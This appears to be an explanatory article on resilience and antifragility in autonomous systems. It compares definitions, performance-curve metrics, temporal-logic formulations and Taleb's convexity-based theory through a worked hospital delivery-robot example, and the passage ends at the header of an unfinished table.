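# Resilience and antifragility in autonomous systems: definitions, formal models and disputes

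## What resilience and antifragility mean, and where the terms come from

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a self-driving car or a warehouse robot. Its designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong, such as failed parts, attacks or changes in the surroundings. Any event that can worsen the system's performance is called a disturbance. A resilient system keeps its essential functions through a disturbance and recovers afterwards, while an antifragile system ends up better because of the disturbance. Researchers mostly accept this distinction in words, but their mathematical definitions are inconsistent with one another, and part of this problem dates from the examples that made the word "antifragility" popular.

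### One robot, four performance curves

Take a delivery robot in a hospital. It carries medicines, linen and blood samples between wards, and it has to cope with blocked corridors, crowds at visiting time and faulty sensors. On an ordinary morning it makes 20 deliveries an hour. A graph of its deliveries per hour over time is its performance curve, and a disturbance shows on the curve as a dip. Suppose that a building crew closes the main corridor from 10 until noon, and closes it again a week later. Four versions of the robot, with made-up figures, might come through like this:

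| Deliveries per hour | 9 to 10 | 10 to 11 (closed) | 11 to 12 (closed) | 12 to 1 | First hour of the next closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust | 20 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| Resilient | 20 | 12 | 17 | 20 | 12 |
| Antifragile | 20 | 12 | 17 | 22 | 18 |

The fragile robot stops at the barrier and waits until the afternoon for a technician. Stopping completely is an extreme case. More generally, a system is fragile if harm grows faster than the disturbance that causes it, as when a crowd of ten people makes the robot miss one delivery and a crowd of twenty makes it miss five. In *Working With Convex Responses* (2022), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who coined the word "antifragile", and the cancer researcher Jeffrey West give the example of a coffee cup, which is damaged more by one large shock than by a long series of small knocks.

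The robust robot barely slows, because its planner already holds a second route of almost the same length. But robustness has a limit. *Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath, 2018) compares a robust system to a building designed for an earthquake of a particular magnitude. Above that magnitude, performance drops quickly. If the crew closed both corridors, the robust robot might do no better than the fragile one.

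The resilient robot has no second route ready. Its deliveries drop to 12 while it searches for one, rise to 17 when it finds a detour through the basement, and return to 20 when the corridor reopens. It keeps no record of this, so the closure a week later reduces its deliveries just as much.

The antifragile robot has the same dip on the first morning, but it stores the detour and learns that the basement lift is the quicker way to the laundry even on ordinary days. Its usual rate rises to 22 deliveries an hour, and it falls only to 18 during the second closure. The robot lost 11 deliveries during the first closure, and at two extra an hour it needs five and a half hours of normal work to make them up.

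The last row shows two improvements, and a robot could have either without the other. It might work faster on ordinary days and still fall to 12 at the next barrier. *Beyond Resilience* (2026), a paper on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, defines a system as antifragile when, after the event, it "performs measurably better on the same bounded stressor". The robot meets this definition because it fell to 12 at the first barrier but only to 18 at the next. Its rise from 20 to 22 on ordinary days doesn't count.

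The standard design for software that adapts in this way is the MAPE-K loop, which Mujumdar and colleagues credit to IBM. The letters stand for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, and for the knowledge the steps share. The monitor reads the sensors and detects that the corridor ahead does not match the map. The analyser determines whether the mismatch calls for a new plan (a barrier does, but a nurse pausing in the doorway does not). The planner works out another sequence of moves to the same ward, the executor carries it out, and the loop starts again. As the loop runs, the system stores what it learns about its surroundings and possible responses, so that later responses can be faster and better. The resilient and antifragile robots in the table could run the same loop, but they differ in whether the knowledge base changes.

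### From springy metal to dependable computers

"Resilience" is by far the older word. It comes from the Latin *resilire*, to spring back, and became a technical term in the nineteenth-century study of materials. A resilient bar returns to its original shape when the load is removed, provided the load stayed below the metal's yield point. The word then spread from mechanics to ecology and psychology, as Alexander (2013) recounts in *Resilience and disaster risk reduction*. The development research service GSDRC, in *disaster resilience on the international agenda*, dates its use in psychology from the 1940s, in ecology from the 1970s and in the social sciences from the 1990s.

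Ecologists changed the meaning of resilience when Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, divided what his field had treated as one property into stability and resilience. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, he defined stability as the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. He defined resilience in terms of persistence. A forest whose insect numbers swing wildly for decades is unstable in this sense, but it is resilient if it is still a forest at the end. The hospital robot could be stable but not resilient if it returns to 20 deliveries within a minute of every small blockage, then fails permanently the first time the fire doors close.

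Engineers mostly kept the idea of a quick return after a disturbance, which Holling later labelled "engineering resilience". Computer scientists started from their existing concept of dependability, which Avizienis and colleagues defined as the ability to deliver a service that can justifiably be trusted. Resilience came to mean the ability to sustain that trust while the system or its surroundings change. There are many ways to measure resilience, and most start from the dip in the performance curve.

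### Taleb's parcel and Taleb's monsters

Taleb, a former trader and a professor of risk engineering at New York University, proposed the word "antifragile" in *Antifragility*, a 2011 essay for the website Edge. He used it for anything that benefits, on average, from variability, and made it the title of a book in 2012.

The book argues that the true opposite of a box of champagne glasses stamped "fragile" would be a parcel stamped "please mishandle", whose contents improve on a rough journey. Nearly everyone who is asked for the opposite of fragile answers "robust" or "solid", but rough handling makes no difference to robust contents. The first chapter, *Between Damocles and Hydra*, illustrates each case with a figure from legend. Damocles, who dines under a sword hanging by one horsehair, is fragile. The Phoenix, which burns and comes back as it was, is robust. The Hydra, which grows two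 heads for every one cut off, is antifragile.

Most engineers would call the Phoenix resilient because it goes down and recovers, but Taleb classes it as robust. He groups the resilient with the robust and separates both from the antifragile. The prologue of *Antifragile* states the difference in a sentence that engineers have quoted ever since: "The resilient resists shocks and stays the same; the antifragile gets better." Anyone who needs to tell a robot that slows to 19 deliveries from one that drops to 12 and recovers has to distinguish robust from resilient, which Taleb did not need to do.

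The prologue also gives a rough test, under which anything with more upside than downside from random events is antifragile, and anything with more downside than upside is fragile. The later paper with West adds that the benefit holds only over a limited range of variation and for one source of variation at a time, and that the system has to survive the worst cases before it can benefit from the rest.

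### Two ideas under one word

Having more upside than downside from variability is different from growing stronger when harmed, as the Hydra does when it grows new heads. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives an example of the first that involves no learning. Oil costs $10, and someone pays $1 for an option to buy it at $10 next year. If the price stays the same, the buyer loses $1. If the price is equally likely to end at $5 or $15, the buyer loses $1 in the bad case and makes $4 in the good case. The average gain is $1.50, although the average oil price is still $10. The option benefits from variability even though the contract itself never changes.

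A robot can also benefit from variation. For example, it might make 20 deliveries in an hour with a medium crowd, 30 in an empty hour and 14 in a packed one. Alternating empty and packed hours then gives an average of 22 deliveries an hour, two more than with a steady medium crowd, even though the robot itself hasn't changed. Mathematicians call this kind of response convex.

The immune system works differently, because an infection changes the body. *Multiscale information processing in the immune system* lists several of the mechanisms. Exposure to a foreign molecule triggers mutations that improve how well antibodies bind to it. The most effective responses multiply, while the poor ones die out. The body also keeps a memory of the encounter, which prepares it for the next one. Exposure could strengthen the body in this way even if germs arrived at a perfectly even rate.

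The Hydra belongs with the immune system here. It gains from harm, but the gain doesn't depend on how evenly the harm is spread over time. Each cut adds one head on balance, so cutting ten heads every day leaves it, on average, with as many heads as cutting none and twenty on alternate days.

Taleb used both kinds of case from the start. Monperrus (2014), in *Principles of Antifragile Software*, notes that "error" in *Antifragile* covers volatility for financial systems as well as attacks and shocks for immune systems. But Taleb did separate the two in places. He calls Mithridatization, taking small doses of a poison to become immune to larger ones, "not quite antifragility", only robustness, and adds that vaccination follows the same approach. Judging by the review *Thriving on Entropy* (2020), the book's summary table also classes Mithridatization as robust. So by Taleb's own account, vaccination,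 the best-known case of exposure making the body stronger, falls short of antifragility. Scientists who cite him have mostly overlooked this distinction. For example, *Temporal, Structural, and Functional Heterogeneities Extend Criticality and Antifragility* presents the Hydra and the immune system together as model cases.

In Falkenblog's *Antifragility is just Hormesis (to the extent it works)* (2019), the finance writer Eric Falkenstein argues that Taleb's formal definition of antifragility is about convexity, while the examples readers remember, such as bones that thicken under stress or early exposure to peanuts, are hormesis, in which small doses of something harmful make an organism stronger. Taleb's answer was that hormesis is only a metaphor for antifragility. Falkenstein also calls the book a fraud, but his argument doesn't show that Taleb meant to deceive anyone. He has a point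 about the examples, because a reader who learned the word from bones and peanuts would not guess that an oil option fits the formal definition better.

A group can also grow stronger while none of its members does. The book makes this point about survivors of a trial, who are sturdier on average than the original group because the weak have died. Similarly, if a hospital owned ten robots and scrapped the three that failed in crowds, the average performance of its robots would rise even though no robot had improved.

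Later definitions often treat the ideas as one. *Ecosystem antifragility* applies the word to anything that "benefits from environmental variability, works better after being disturbed", as if the two properties were the same. The option benefits from variability but does not work better after being disturbed. A robot that learns its detours does work better after being disturbed, but variability still harms it if it loses more in packed hours than it gains in empty ones.

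### Who took the word up

Taleb and West trace the idea of antifragility to financial derivatives, whose traders had terms for a position that profits from volatility before the word "antifragility" existed. Risk analysts want to use the idea to judge how badly rare events would hurt a bank or a portfolio without having to predict those events.

Control engineers want to steer a naturally fragile system so that it becomes less fragile or even gains from disturbances. *Antifragile perimeter control* (2024) applies this idea to city traffic. Road networks are naturally fragile, and its controller regulates the flow of vehicles across the edge of a district. Complexity scientists, who study how many interacting parts produce order, want a measure that works for both living networks and machines. The complexity scientist Carlos Gershenson argues in *Guiding the Self-Organization of Cyber-Physical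 Systems* that no single level of antifragility is best, because a system needs more of it the more its environment varies. A robot in a quiet clinic with wide corridors, for example, would have little use for a large number of alternative routes.

Monperrus applied the idea of antifragility to software early on. He wanted programs that improve when they meet errors, and he pointed to Netflix, whose Chaos Monkey program crashes the company's own servers at random to exercise their recovery. The idea has lasted longer among researchers on self-adaptive systems, meaning software that monitors itself and changes its own behaviour or structure while running. They want a system that makes itself more resilient the longer it operates. Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) describe antifragility this way in *RESMETRIC*, as did the participants in a 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, according to Burton,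 Calinescu and Mirandola's report, *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems*.

Machine-learning researchers took up antifragility later. *Position* (2025) proposes systems that learn from near-failures and deliberate attacks to widen the range of conditions in which they operate safely. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026), a study of language-model agents that work in teams, separates the statistical, option-like sense of antifragility from actual improvement under stress. Its method detects where variation in the stress on a team looks useful in the statistical sense, but does not yet turn that variation into better behaviour. The paper calls whether anyone can do so the "key open question".

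## The view that resilience is the goal: withstand, recover and adapt

Many engineers would be content with a robot that withstands most disturbances, recovers from the rest and adapts as its surroundings change. They would call that robot resilient, and they doubt that "antifragile" means anything more. Whether they are right depends on how much "resilience" already covers, both in the measures engineers calculate and in the definitions they dispute.

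### Measuring a dip

Let P(t) stand for the robot's performance at time t, as a share of its ordinary 20 deliveries an hour, so that 12 deliveries count as 0.6. One of the most popular measures of resilience is the area under the performance curve, averaged over a period of length T:

A = (1/T) ∫ P(t) dt

A robot that never slows scores 1. The area is easy to calculate because nobody has to decide when a dip starts or ends, but this also means that one terrible hour can have little effect on the score for a long and otherwise good shift.

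Other measures describe the dip in performance. The lowest level is the smallest value of P(t). The recovery rate is 1 divided by the length of the dip. The recovery level is the performance at which the system settles afterwards. Koenig and colleagues, whose RESMETRIC software calculates all of these, also include two ratios from earlier work. Adaptive capacity is the level after the dip divided by the level before it. Recovery ability is the performance regained after the lowest point divided by the performance lost on the way down.

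A hospital might also set a minimum acceptable level, θ. It can then count the hours below θ, or add up the shortfall, which is the area between the threshold and the curve wherever the curve runs below it:

S = ∫ max(0, θ − P(t)) dt

With a threshold of 15 deliveries an hour, the four robots score as follows between 9 and 1 on the day of the first closure:

| Measure | Fragile | Robust | Resilient | Antifragile |
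|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Lowest level | 0 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Recovery rate (per hour) | No recovery yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adaptive capacity | No recovery yet | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Recovery ability | No recovery yet | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Hours below 15 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortfall below 15 (deliveries) | 45 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The recovery rate is the same for three of the robots because each dip lasted two hours, although the robust robot lost 2 deliveries and the resilient one lost 11. Adaptive capacity and recovery ability distinguish the antifragile robot most clearly from the resilient one, so existing measures of resilience can already record that a system came back better than before. Some measures are less suited to this. RESMETRIC requires performance values between 0 and 1, which works for a server because it can't do better than answer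 every request. For the delivery robot, someone has to choose the maximum in advance, and if they choose 20 deliveries an hour, a rate of 22 falls outside the scale.

Burton and colleagues report that participants in the Dagstuhl seminar wanted to define both resilience and antifragility using two measures from control engineering, settling time and overshoot. Settling time runs from the start of the disturbance until performance enters a narrow band around its target and stays there. If the band is 5% either side of 20 deliveries an hour, the resilient robot settles in two hours. Overshoot is the amount by which performance exceeds the target during recovery. A robot that clears its backlog at 24 deliveries an hour before dropping back to 20 has overshot by 20%.

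Both measures depend on the target chosen. The antifragile robot's new rate of 22 deliveries an hour is a permanent 10% overshoot if the target is its old rate of 20, and the robot never settles. If the target is 22, it settles at noon with no overshoot. Whoever applies the measures has to decide whether the hospital wanted 20 deliveries an hour or whether that was only what the robot used to manage.

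### Two dips with the same area

Koenig and colleagues warn that a deep, short dip in performance and a shallow, long one can have the same area under the curve. For example, two robots might each normally make 20 deliveries an hour over an eight-hour shift. If one stops completely for an hour and the other slows to 16 deliveries an hour for five hours, each loses 20 of its 160 deliveries.

| Measure | Stopped for 1 hour | Slowed to 16 for 5 hours |
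|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Lowest level | 0 | 0.8 |
| Recovery rate (per hour) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Hours below 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Hours below 18 | 1 | 5 |
| Shortfall below 18 (deliveries) | 18 | 10 |

A laboratory waiting for an urgent blood sample would much prefer the slow robot, but a manager who wants everything back to normal by lunchtime might prefer the one that stopped. The threshold matters as much as the choice of measure. If the threshold is 15 deliveries an hour, only the complete stop counts as a problem. If it is 18, the slow robot spends five times as long below it as the robot that stopped, though its total shortfall is still smaller.

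Several researchers have tried to avoid choosing between measures by combining them into one score. RESMETRIC's score multiplies the lowest performance level, the recovery, the steepness of the recovery relative to the decline, and a factor that shrinks as the average loss grows. Because the score is a product, any robot that stops completely gets zero, however fast it restarts. The steepness term has no upper limit, so a very quick recovery can outweigh the other terms.

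Koenig and colleagues based their combined measure on an earlier one that had another flaw. The earlier measure calculated average loss by comparing performance during the dip with the level before it, so if the system came back better than before, the loss could turn negative and spoil the score. Koenig and colleagues fixed this by adding 1 to the loss. The flaw suggests that the original measure's designers expected a system to return to normal at best.

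### From one dip to the next

The hospital wants to predict what will happen, but a performance curve only records past events. Strigini (2012), in *Fault tolerance and resilience*, describes two further families of measures that help with prediction. One is the size of the disturbance a system can tolerate, such as the number of failed components a computer can mask or the angle from which a ship can right itself. The other is the coverage factor, the probability that a system delivers correct service given that a disturbance has occurred.

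Coverage depends on the mix of disturbances. Suppose a robot copes with 99% of blocked corridors but only 50% of sensor faults. In a hospital where nine disturbances in ten are blocked corridors and the rest are sensor faults, its coverage is 94%. In a dusty hospital where the two are equally common, the same robot's coverage is about 75%. Strigini makes the general point that environments cannot be ranked on a single scale of "stressfulness" so that a good score in one guarantees a good score in an easier one. He also notes that a test which packs many disturbances into a short time can defeat slow recovery processes that would work well in ordinary use.

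### Resilience as a logical formula

Averages and minima suit a robot that only makes deliveries, but a self-driving car must meet requirements about the order and timing of events. For such systems, researchers have expressed resilience in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. One version, signal temporal logic (STL), handles quantities that vary over time. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses it to define resilience for systems in which software controls physical machinery, and starts with the example of lane keeping. A rule that the car must never leave its lane is too strict, because a neighbouring vehicle may briefly force it out. The car should return quickly and then stay in its lane for as long as possible.

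If φ is the requirement, α the time allowed for recovery and β the time for which the recovery has to last, their formula is:

R(φ) = ¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

The sign ¬ means "not", U means "until" and G means "always". In words, φ is false until some moment no later than α, then stays true for at least β. If φ is already true, it only has to stay true for β.

The formula gives a yes or a no. To express how resilient a system is, Chen and colleagues attach two numbers:

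recoverability = α − (time until φ becomes true)

durability = (time for which φ then stays true) − β

A positive number means that the system met the bound with time to spare, and a negative one that it missed.

In this example, φ is "at least 15 deliveries an hour". After a disruption, φ must be restored within two hours and then hold for 48 hours. The robots work around the clock, and the record covers two weeks, starting when the corridor first closes at 10. We assume that a technician restarts the fragile robot at 3 p.m. and that nothing goes wrong except the two closures.

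| Robot | Recoverability (hours) | Durability (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 2 − 5 = −3 | 163 − 48 = 115 |
| Robust | 2 − 0 = 2 | 336 − 48 = 288 |
| Resilient | 2 − 1 = 1 | 167 − 48 = 119 |
| Antifragile | 2 − 1 = 1 | 335 − 48 = 287 |

The resilient and antifragile robots recover equally fast. But at the second closure the resilient robot drops below 15 again, while the antifragile one falls only to 18 and so never breaks the requirement again. The detour it learned gives it an extra 168 hours of durability. This partly supports the view that resilience already includes learning, but the resilient robot would also have scored 287, without learning anything, if the builders had never come back.

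Chen and colleagues keep the two numbers separate because one system may recover faster while another holds out longer. Their method keeps both (3, 3) and (2, 5), since neither score is better than the other. But a system that meets both bounds always ranks above one that misses either, so (1, 1) ranks above (−2, 3).

Their formula also differs from the usual definition of stability, which accepts any lasting recovery before the deadline. If the robot recovers for ten minutes, fails again and then recovers for good within the two hours, it is stable but not resilient, because only the first recovery counts toward resilience.

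In a simulated test, a drone delivered packages to two rooftops and had to stay at least 1.5 metres from the nearest building. The load made it spiral as it climbed, and it broke the rule repeatedly. With α and β each set to four seconds, the rule "always keep your distance" scored −73.3 for recoverability, because the drone did not stop breaking it until 77.3 seconds into the flight. When the researchers scored each violation in the same flight separately, the slowest recovery missed its deadline by a quarter of a second. A follow-up, *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), presents a controller that tries to maximise recoverability and durability together.

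A rival definition puts the size of the disturbance first. Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, define resilience as the largest disturbance under which a system still meets its requirement:

g(x) = sup { ε ≥ 0 : every path from x with disturbances no larger than ε satisfies ψ }

Here x is the starting state, ψ is the requirement, and "sup" is the upper limit of the qualifying values. If the system fails even without a disturbance, its resilience is zero.

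Suppose the delivery robot must stay within 40 centimetres of the middle of a corridor. Every second it halves its distance from the middle, and passers-by then push it sideways by up to ε. If every push goes the same way, the robot drifts towards a distance of 2ε, so its resilience over a long journey is about 20 centimetres per push. If the robot must also meet a second requirement, its overall resilience is the smaller of the values for the two requirements.

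This measures how much the robot withstands, and recovery speed matters only if ψ includes a deadline. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to systems that change continuously and to signal temporal logic. It reserves "robustness" for how well a system meets its requirement under a given disturbance. A system can therefore be highly resilient by one definition and not by another.

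### The case that antifragility adds nothing

Computer scientists had an orderly vocabulary for these ideas before Taleb wrote about fragility. The dependability taxonomy that Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr published in 2004 has separate branches for threats, attributes and means.

The threats form a chain. A fault, such as a scratch on the delivery robot's laser scanner, causes an error, such as a wall on its map where no wall exists. The error becomes a failure when the robot stops and a blood sample arrives late. The late sample is in turn a new fault for the ward waiting for it. People judge whether to trust a system by its attributes, such as availability, reliability, safety and maintainability. The means are preventing, tolerating, removing and forecasting faults.

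Jean-Claude Laprie later broadened the focus from faults to changes of every kind. He defined resilience as "the persistence of dependability when facing changes", a definition other researchers cite from Laprie (2008), *From Dependability to Resilience*. In his slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, he includes changes that may last seconds or years and may be unforeseen, such as a new type of threat. He lists a system's ability to evolve by itself, which he equates with adaptation, among the technologies for resilience. He also describes a planned project to inject disturbances into copies of a system while the original keeps running. Laprie treated self-adaptation and deliberate disturbance, two of the main practices that supporters of antifragile software recommend, as part of resilience.

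In *A Visit to the Jungle of Terminology*, Algirdas Avizienis (2017) compared nine popular terms, including robustness, survivability, self-healing and resilience, with the 2004 taxonomy. He concluded that they added no concept the taxonomy did not already contain, according to Grassi, Mirandola and Perez-Palacin (2024) in *A conceptual and architectural characterization of antifragile systems*. Antifragility was not one of the nine, so extending his conclusion to it is a new argument, though an easy one to make because people also use "antifragile" for systems that heal themselves and survive.

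Safety researchers reached a broad notion of resilience by a different route, studying hospitals, railways and power plants, where both people and machines have to cope with surprises. *Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) sorts the uses of the word into rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability. A robot that returns to 20 deliveries after the corridor reopens has rebounded, and one that barely slows is robust. Graceful extensibility is about handling surprises at the edge of what a system can do. For example, when both corridors close, the robot hands the blood samples to a porter and keeps delivering linen. Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting as conditions change. The robot and the people who run it show this if they can still deal with new surprises after ten years in which the hospital adds two wings and replaces its lifts.

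Most measures on a performance curve record rebound or robustness, but sustained adaptability is much closer to what supporters of antifragility want. In *Essential Characteristics of Resilience*, Woods says that every system adapts to some degree, so he reserves "resilience" for handling situations outside the range that a system's ordinary adaptation prepares it for. By that standard, a robot that finds a detour through the basement may not be showing resilience, since detours may fall within its ordinary range.

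Other definitions explicitly include learning and even improvement. *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems* (Campean, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) collects several. Erik Hollnagel and his co-authors defined resilience in 2006 as the ability to adjust before, during or after "changes, disturbances, and opportunities". The US National Academy of Sciences' definition includes the ability to "more successfully adapt to adverse events". The European research project ReSIST, whose work Strigini describes, settled on the ability to "deliver, maintain, improve service" under threats and changes. Strigini also describes a recurring argument for defences that develop as they meet new problems, which he likens to the human immune system, a standard example of antifragility.

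On this view, detecting antifragility also requires no new measure, because it can be calculated by subtracting the robot's resilience at the first closure from its resilience at the second. RESMETRIC similarly calculates antifragility from changes in its resilience measures.

One can also question whether learning is valuable in itself. Strigini imagines two computers in a room full of electrical noise. Computer A has heavy shielding and is barely affected. Computer B suffers frequent brief failures and recovers from them. If B sometimes fails permanently and A never does, A's lack of "resilience" is no handicap, because the user wants correct service. Likewise, at the second closure the robust robot makes 19 deliveries an hour and the antifragile one, even after learning, makes 18. Strigini defends computer B on the grounds that its recovery mechanisms will probably help in situations where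 shielding would be useless. The same defence applies to a learning robot, but the strength of that defence depends on how often those situations arise.

### Changes in what people know

In *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications*, Aven (2015) compared Taleb's concept with the common principles of risk management and found that it was not redundant. Aven concluded that it "adds an important contribution" because it draws attention to how risk and performance develop over time, and to the need for some variation and risk now to achieve high performance later. For example, a robot that never met a blocked corridor would never have discovered the basement lift. This argument is a good answer to risk analysts who treat every disturbance as harmful, but a weaker one to Laprie, who already wanted engineers to inject disturbances on purpose.

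Grassi and colleagues agree with Avizienis that the dependability taxonomy covers resilience, but they argue that it has no proper category for a change in what people know about a system.

Their example is a network of computers or mobile robots of several types. Its engineers assume that malware spreads only between machines of the same type, because different types run different software. Then an infection spreads from one type to another. The engineers are right to trust the network less now, although the weakness was always there and only their knowledge of it has changed. The chain of threats here starts with a discovery, which turns a hidden error into a known one, whereas in the 2004 taxonomy it starts with a fault.

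Engineers try to avoid or tolerate faults, but a discovery that can lead to a better version of the system is worth provoking. Grassi and colleagues therefore add a new category of means to the dependability taxonomy, in which engineers trigger changes, for example by injecting faults or attacking a machine-learning model, and use what they learn. They also find that none of the taxonomy's existing attributes "fits well" for a system that uses new knowledge to become more dependable, so they propose antifragility as a new attribute.

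The taxonomy has a gap, though not a large one, because none of its attributes requires a system to improve with experience. Maintainability comes nearest, since it concerns how readily engineers can repair or change a system, but a robot can be easy to update and learn nothing. A reliable robot may be no more reliable next year than it is today. A defender of the taxonomy could reply that its means already include removing faults during operation, and that storing a detour is a small case of this. That is true, but a hospital chooses a robot by its attributes. It can ask for one that is available 99% of the time, and it might reasonably ask for one that handles each closure better than the last. It would then need a way to check for that improvement, and Grassi and colleagues left the measurement of antifragility to future work.

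### Narrow and broad readings of resilience

Grassi and colleagues notice that researchers use "resilience" in two ways. In the narrow sense it means fault tolerance, as it did in the 2004 taxonomy. In the broad sense it means coping with change by whatever means, as in Laprie's definition. The definitions can be set side by side according to what they demand of a system:

| Reading of resilience | Requires adaptation or learning | Requires improvement |
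|---|---|---|
| Fault tolerance (2004 taxonomy) | No | No |
| Rebound or robustness (Woods) | No | No |
| Persistence of dependability (Laprie) | When changes call for it | No |
| Sustained adaptability (Woods) | Yes | No |
| "More successfully adapt" (US National Academy of Sciences) | Yes | Yes, in how it adapts |
| "Deliver, maintain, improve service" (ReSIST) | When changes call for it | Yes |

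Antifragility adds something to resilience if resilience means only fault tolerance or rebound, but if resilience includes improvement, a system that learns from disturbances is already resilient in a demanding sense. Grassi and colleagues recommend reserving "resilience" for the broad sense. Their own concept of antifragility is then a type of resilience, whereas Taleb places antifragility beyond resilience.

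Laprie's and Woods's definitions leave more room for disagreement, because to persist or sustain means to maintain a level. A robot that adapts to every new wing and always returns to 20 deliveries an hour satisfies both definitions but never improves. Anyone who wants 22 has to specify improvement separately, whatever they call it. Antifragility is therefore redundant if it means adaptation, but if it means improvement, it is redundant only under the broadest definitions of resilience.

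This view hardly addresses the option-like kind of antifragility. A robot that makes more deliveries when empty and packed hours alternate than when the crowd is steady gains from variability without having to recover or learn. None of these definitions of resilience requires such a gain.

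## The view that antifragility is a convex response to variability

Researchers in finance, cancer medicine and control engineering define antifragility as this gain from variability. Anyone who can draw a system's response curve can check whether the system meets the definition, but the answer depends on which part of the curve they draw and whose benefit it measures.

### Two corridors and Jensen's inequality

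Suppose the hospital robot carries blood samples to the laboratory by one of two corridors. Corridor B always takes 10 minutes. Corridor A also takes 10 minutes on a steady day, but on a varied day it takes either 6 or 14 minutes, with equal odds, so its average is still 10. The robot uses a camera to see how crowded corridor A is and picks the quicker corridor before setting off.

On a steady day every trip takes 10 minutes. On a varied day the robot uses corridor A when it is clear, which takes 6 minutes, and corridor B when A is crowded, which takes 10. The average trip takes (6 + 10)/2 = 8 minutes, two minutes less than on a steady day. The robot follows the same rule on every trip, so the saving does not come from learning. More variation saves more time. If corridor A takes either 2 or 18 minutes, the average trip takes 6.

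The robot gains only because it sees the delay before it chooses. If it had to choose in advance, it would average 10 minutes on either corridor.

Jensen's inequality, published in 1906, gives the general rule. A function f is convex over a range if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If f is convex and a random input X stays within the range, then

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

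where E stands for the average. In words, the average of the outcomes is at least the outcome of the average input. For a concave function, which bends downward, the inequality is reversed, and for a straight line the two sides are equal. The left side minus the right side is the Jensen gain.

For the robot, let f be the minutes saved compared with always using corridor B, and a the time through corridor A:

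f(a) = max(0, 10 − a)

The graph falls until a reaches 10 and is flat after that, so it is convex. The robot saves nothing on a steady day and an average of (4 + 0)/2 = 2 minutes on a varied one, so the Jensen gain is 2 minutes. If f measured minutes taken instead of minutes saved, the same robot would have a concave curve, and a lower average would be better. To tell from the curvature whether variability helps, we need to know whether a higher output is better or worse.

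The graph has the same shape as the payoff of an option to sell. Corridor B limits the loss and corridor A leaves room for gains. Taleb and West call a system locally antifragile over an interval if its response there is convex on average, or if its expected outcome improves as the input becomes more spread out.

### Sensitivity in the bad tail

A system can perform well on average and still do badly much of the time. Suppose a robot makes 20 deliveries an hour when crowds are constant, but when they vary it makes 32 an hour half the time and 10 an hour the other half. The average rises to 21, so the Jensen gain is positive, but a hospital that needs at least 12 deliveries an hour gets too few half the time.

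Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, which a journal published in 2013, therefore start from the bad outcomes. Let x be an outcome such as deliveries per hour, p(x) its probability density, Ω a central value and K a lower threshold at which results become serious. They compare two quantities:

s⁻ = ∫ (Ω − x) p(x) dx, over all x below Ω

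ξ(K) = ∫ (Ω − x) p(x) dx, over all x below K

Both add up shortfalls from the centre, weighted by probability. The quantity s⁻ includes every below-centre result and so describes how widely the bad side spreads, while ξ(K) includes only the serious results. Fragility at K is the rate at which serious shortfall grows as the spread grows:

V(K) = ∂ξ(K)/∂s⁻

Suppose the robot averages 20 deliveries an hour, its results follow a bell curve, and trouble starts below 10. If the standard deviation is 4, the serious shortfall ξ is about 0.07 deliveries an hour. If the standard deviation is a quarter larger, at 5, ξ nearly quadruples to about 0.27. V is about 0.5 over this interval, which means that about half of the added shortfall comes from hours below the threshold. An engineer who slightly underestimated the spread would greatly underestimate the number of hours below 10. For this reason, Taleb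 and Douady treat fragility to variation and fragility to errors in a model as the same problem.

Hardly anyone knows the probabilities of a robot's worst hours. It is often easier to find out how the robot responds to something outside it, such as a crowd. Taleb and Douady write this as Y = φ(X), where X is the outside source, Y is the result and φ is the response, and they call the resulting fragility "inherited". Their transfer theorem covers responses that rise with X below the centre and leave the centre itself unchanged. Y is then more fragile than X at the matching threshold if and only if

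∫ w(x) φ″(x) dx < 0, over all x below Ω

Here φ″ is the second derivative, which is negative where the response bends downward, and w is a weight that depends on the threshold and on the distribution of X. A second theorem shows that w is positive throughout the bad tail if the threshold is far enough out. If the response bends downward in that tail and is straight between the tail and the centre, Y must then be more fragile than X. For a bell curve, "far enough" means about 1.6 standard deviations below the centre. Engineers can therefore learn something about the risk of very bad results from the shape of the response, even if they have the probabilities wrong.

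Taleb and Douady also argue that anything that has survived everyday use must be harmed disproportionately by large shocks. If the damage from a fall were proportional to its height, so that jumping down one millimetre did a tiny fraction of the damage of a thirty-foot fall, a person would die within hours from walking around and touching things. The earth also has about 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day, and houses could not withstand them if they did damage in proportion to their size. This argument is convincing for coffee cups and houses, but less so for machines with replaceable parts. A hospital robot's tyres, for example, wear roughly in proportion to the distance it travels, and the hospital replaces them.

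Antifragility is not just the reverse of fragility in this theory, because it has two conditions. The fragility of the bad tail has to stay below a set limit. The good tail also has to respond to extra spread at least as strongly as the good tail of the source does, after an adjustment for scale. Taleb and Douady conclude that no single number can measure antifragility. They sort responses by whether extreme results are common (a fat tail) or rare (a thin one), and a robot can illustrate each type:

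| Type | Bad tail | Good tail | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
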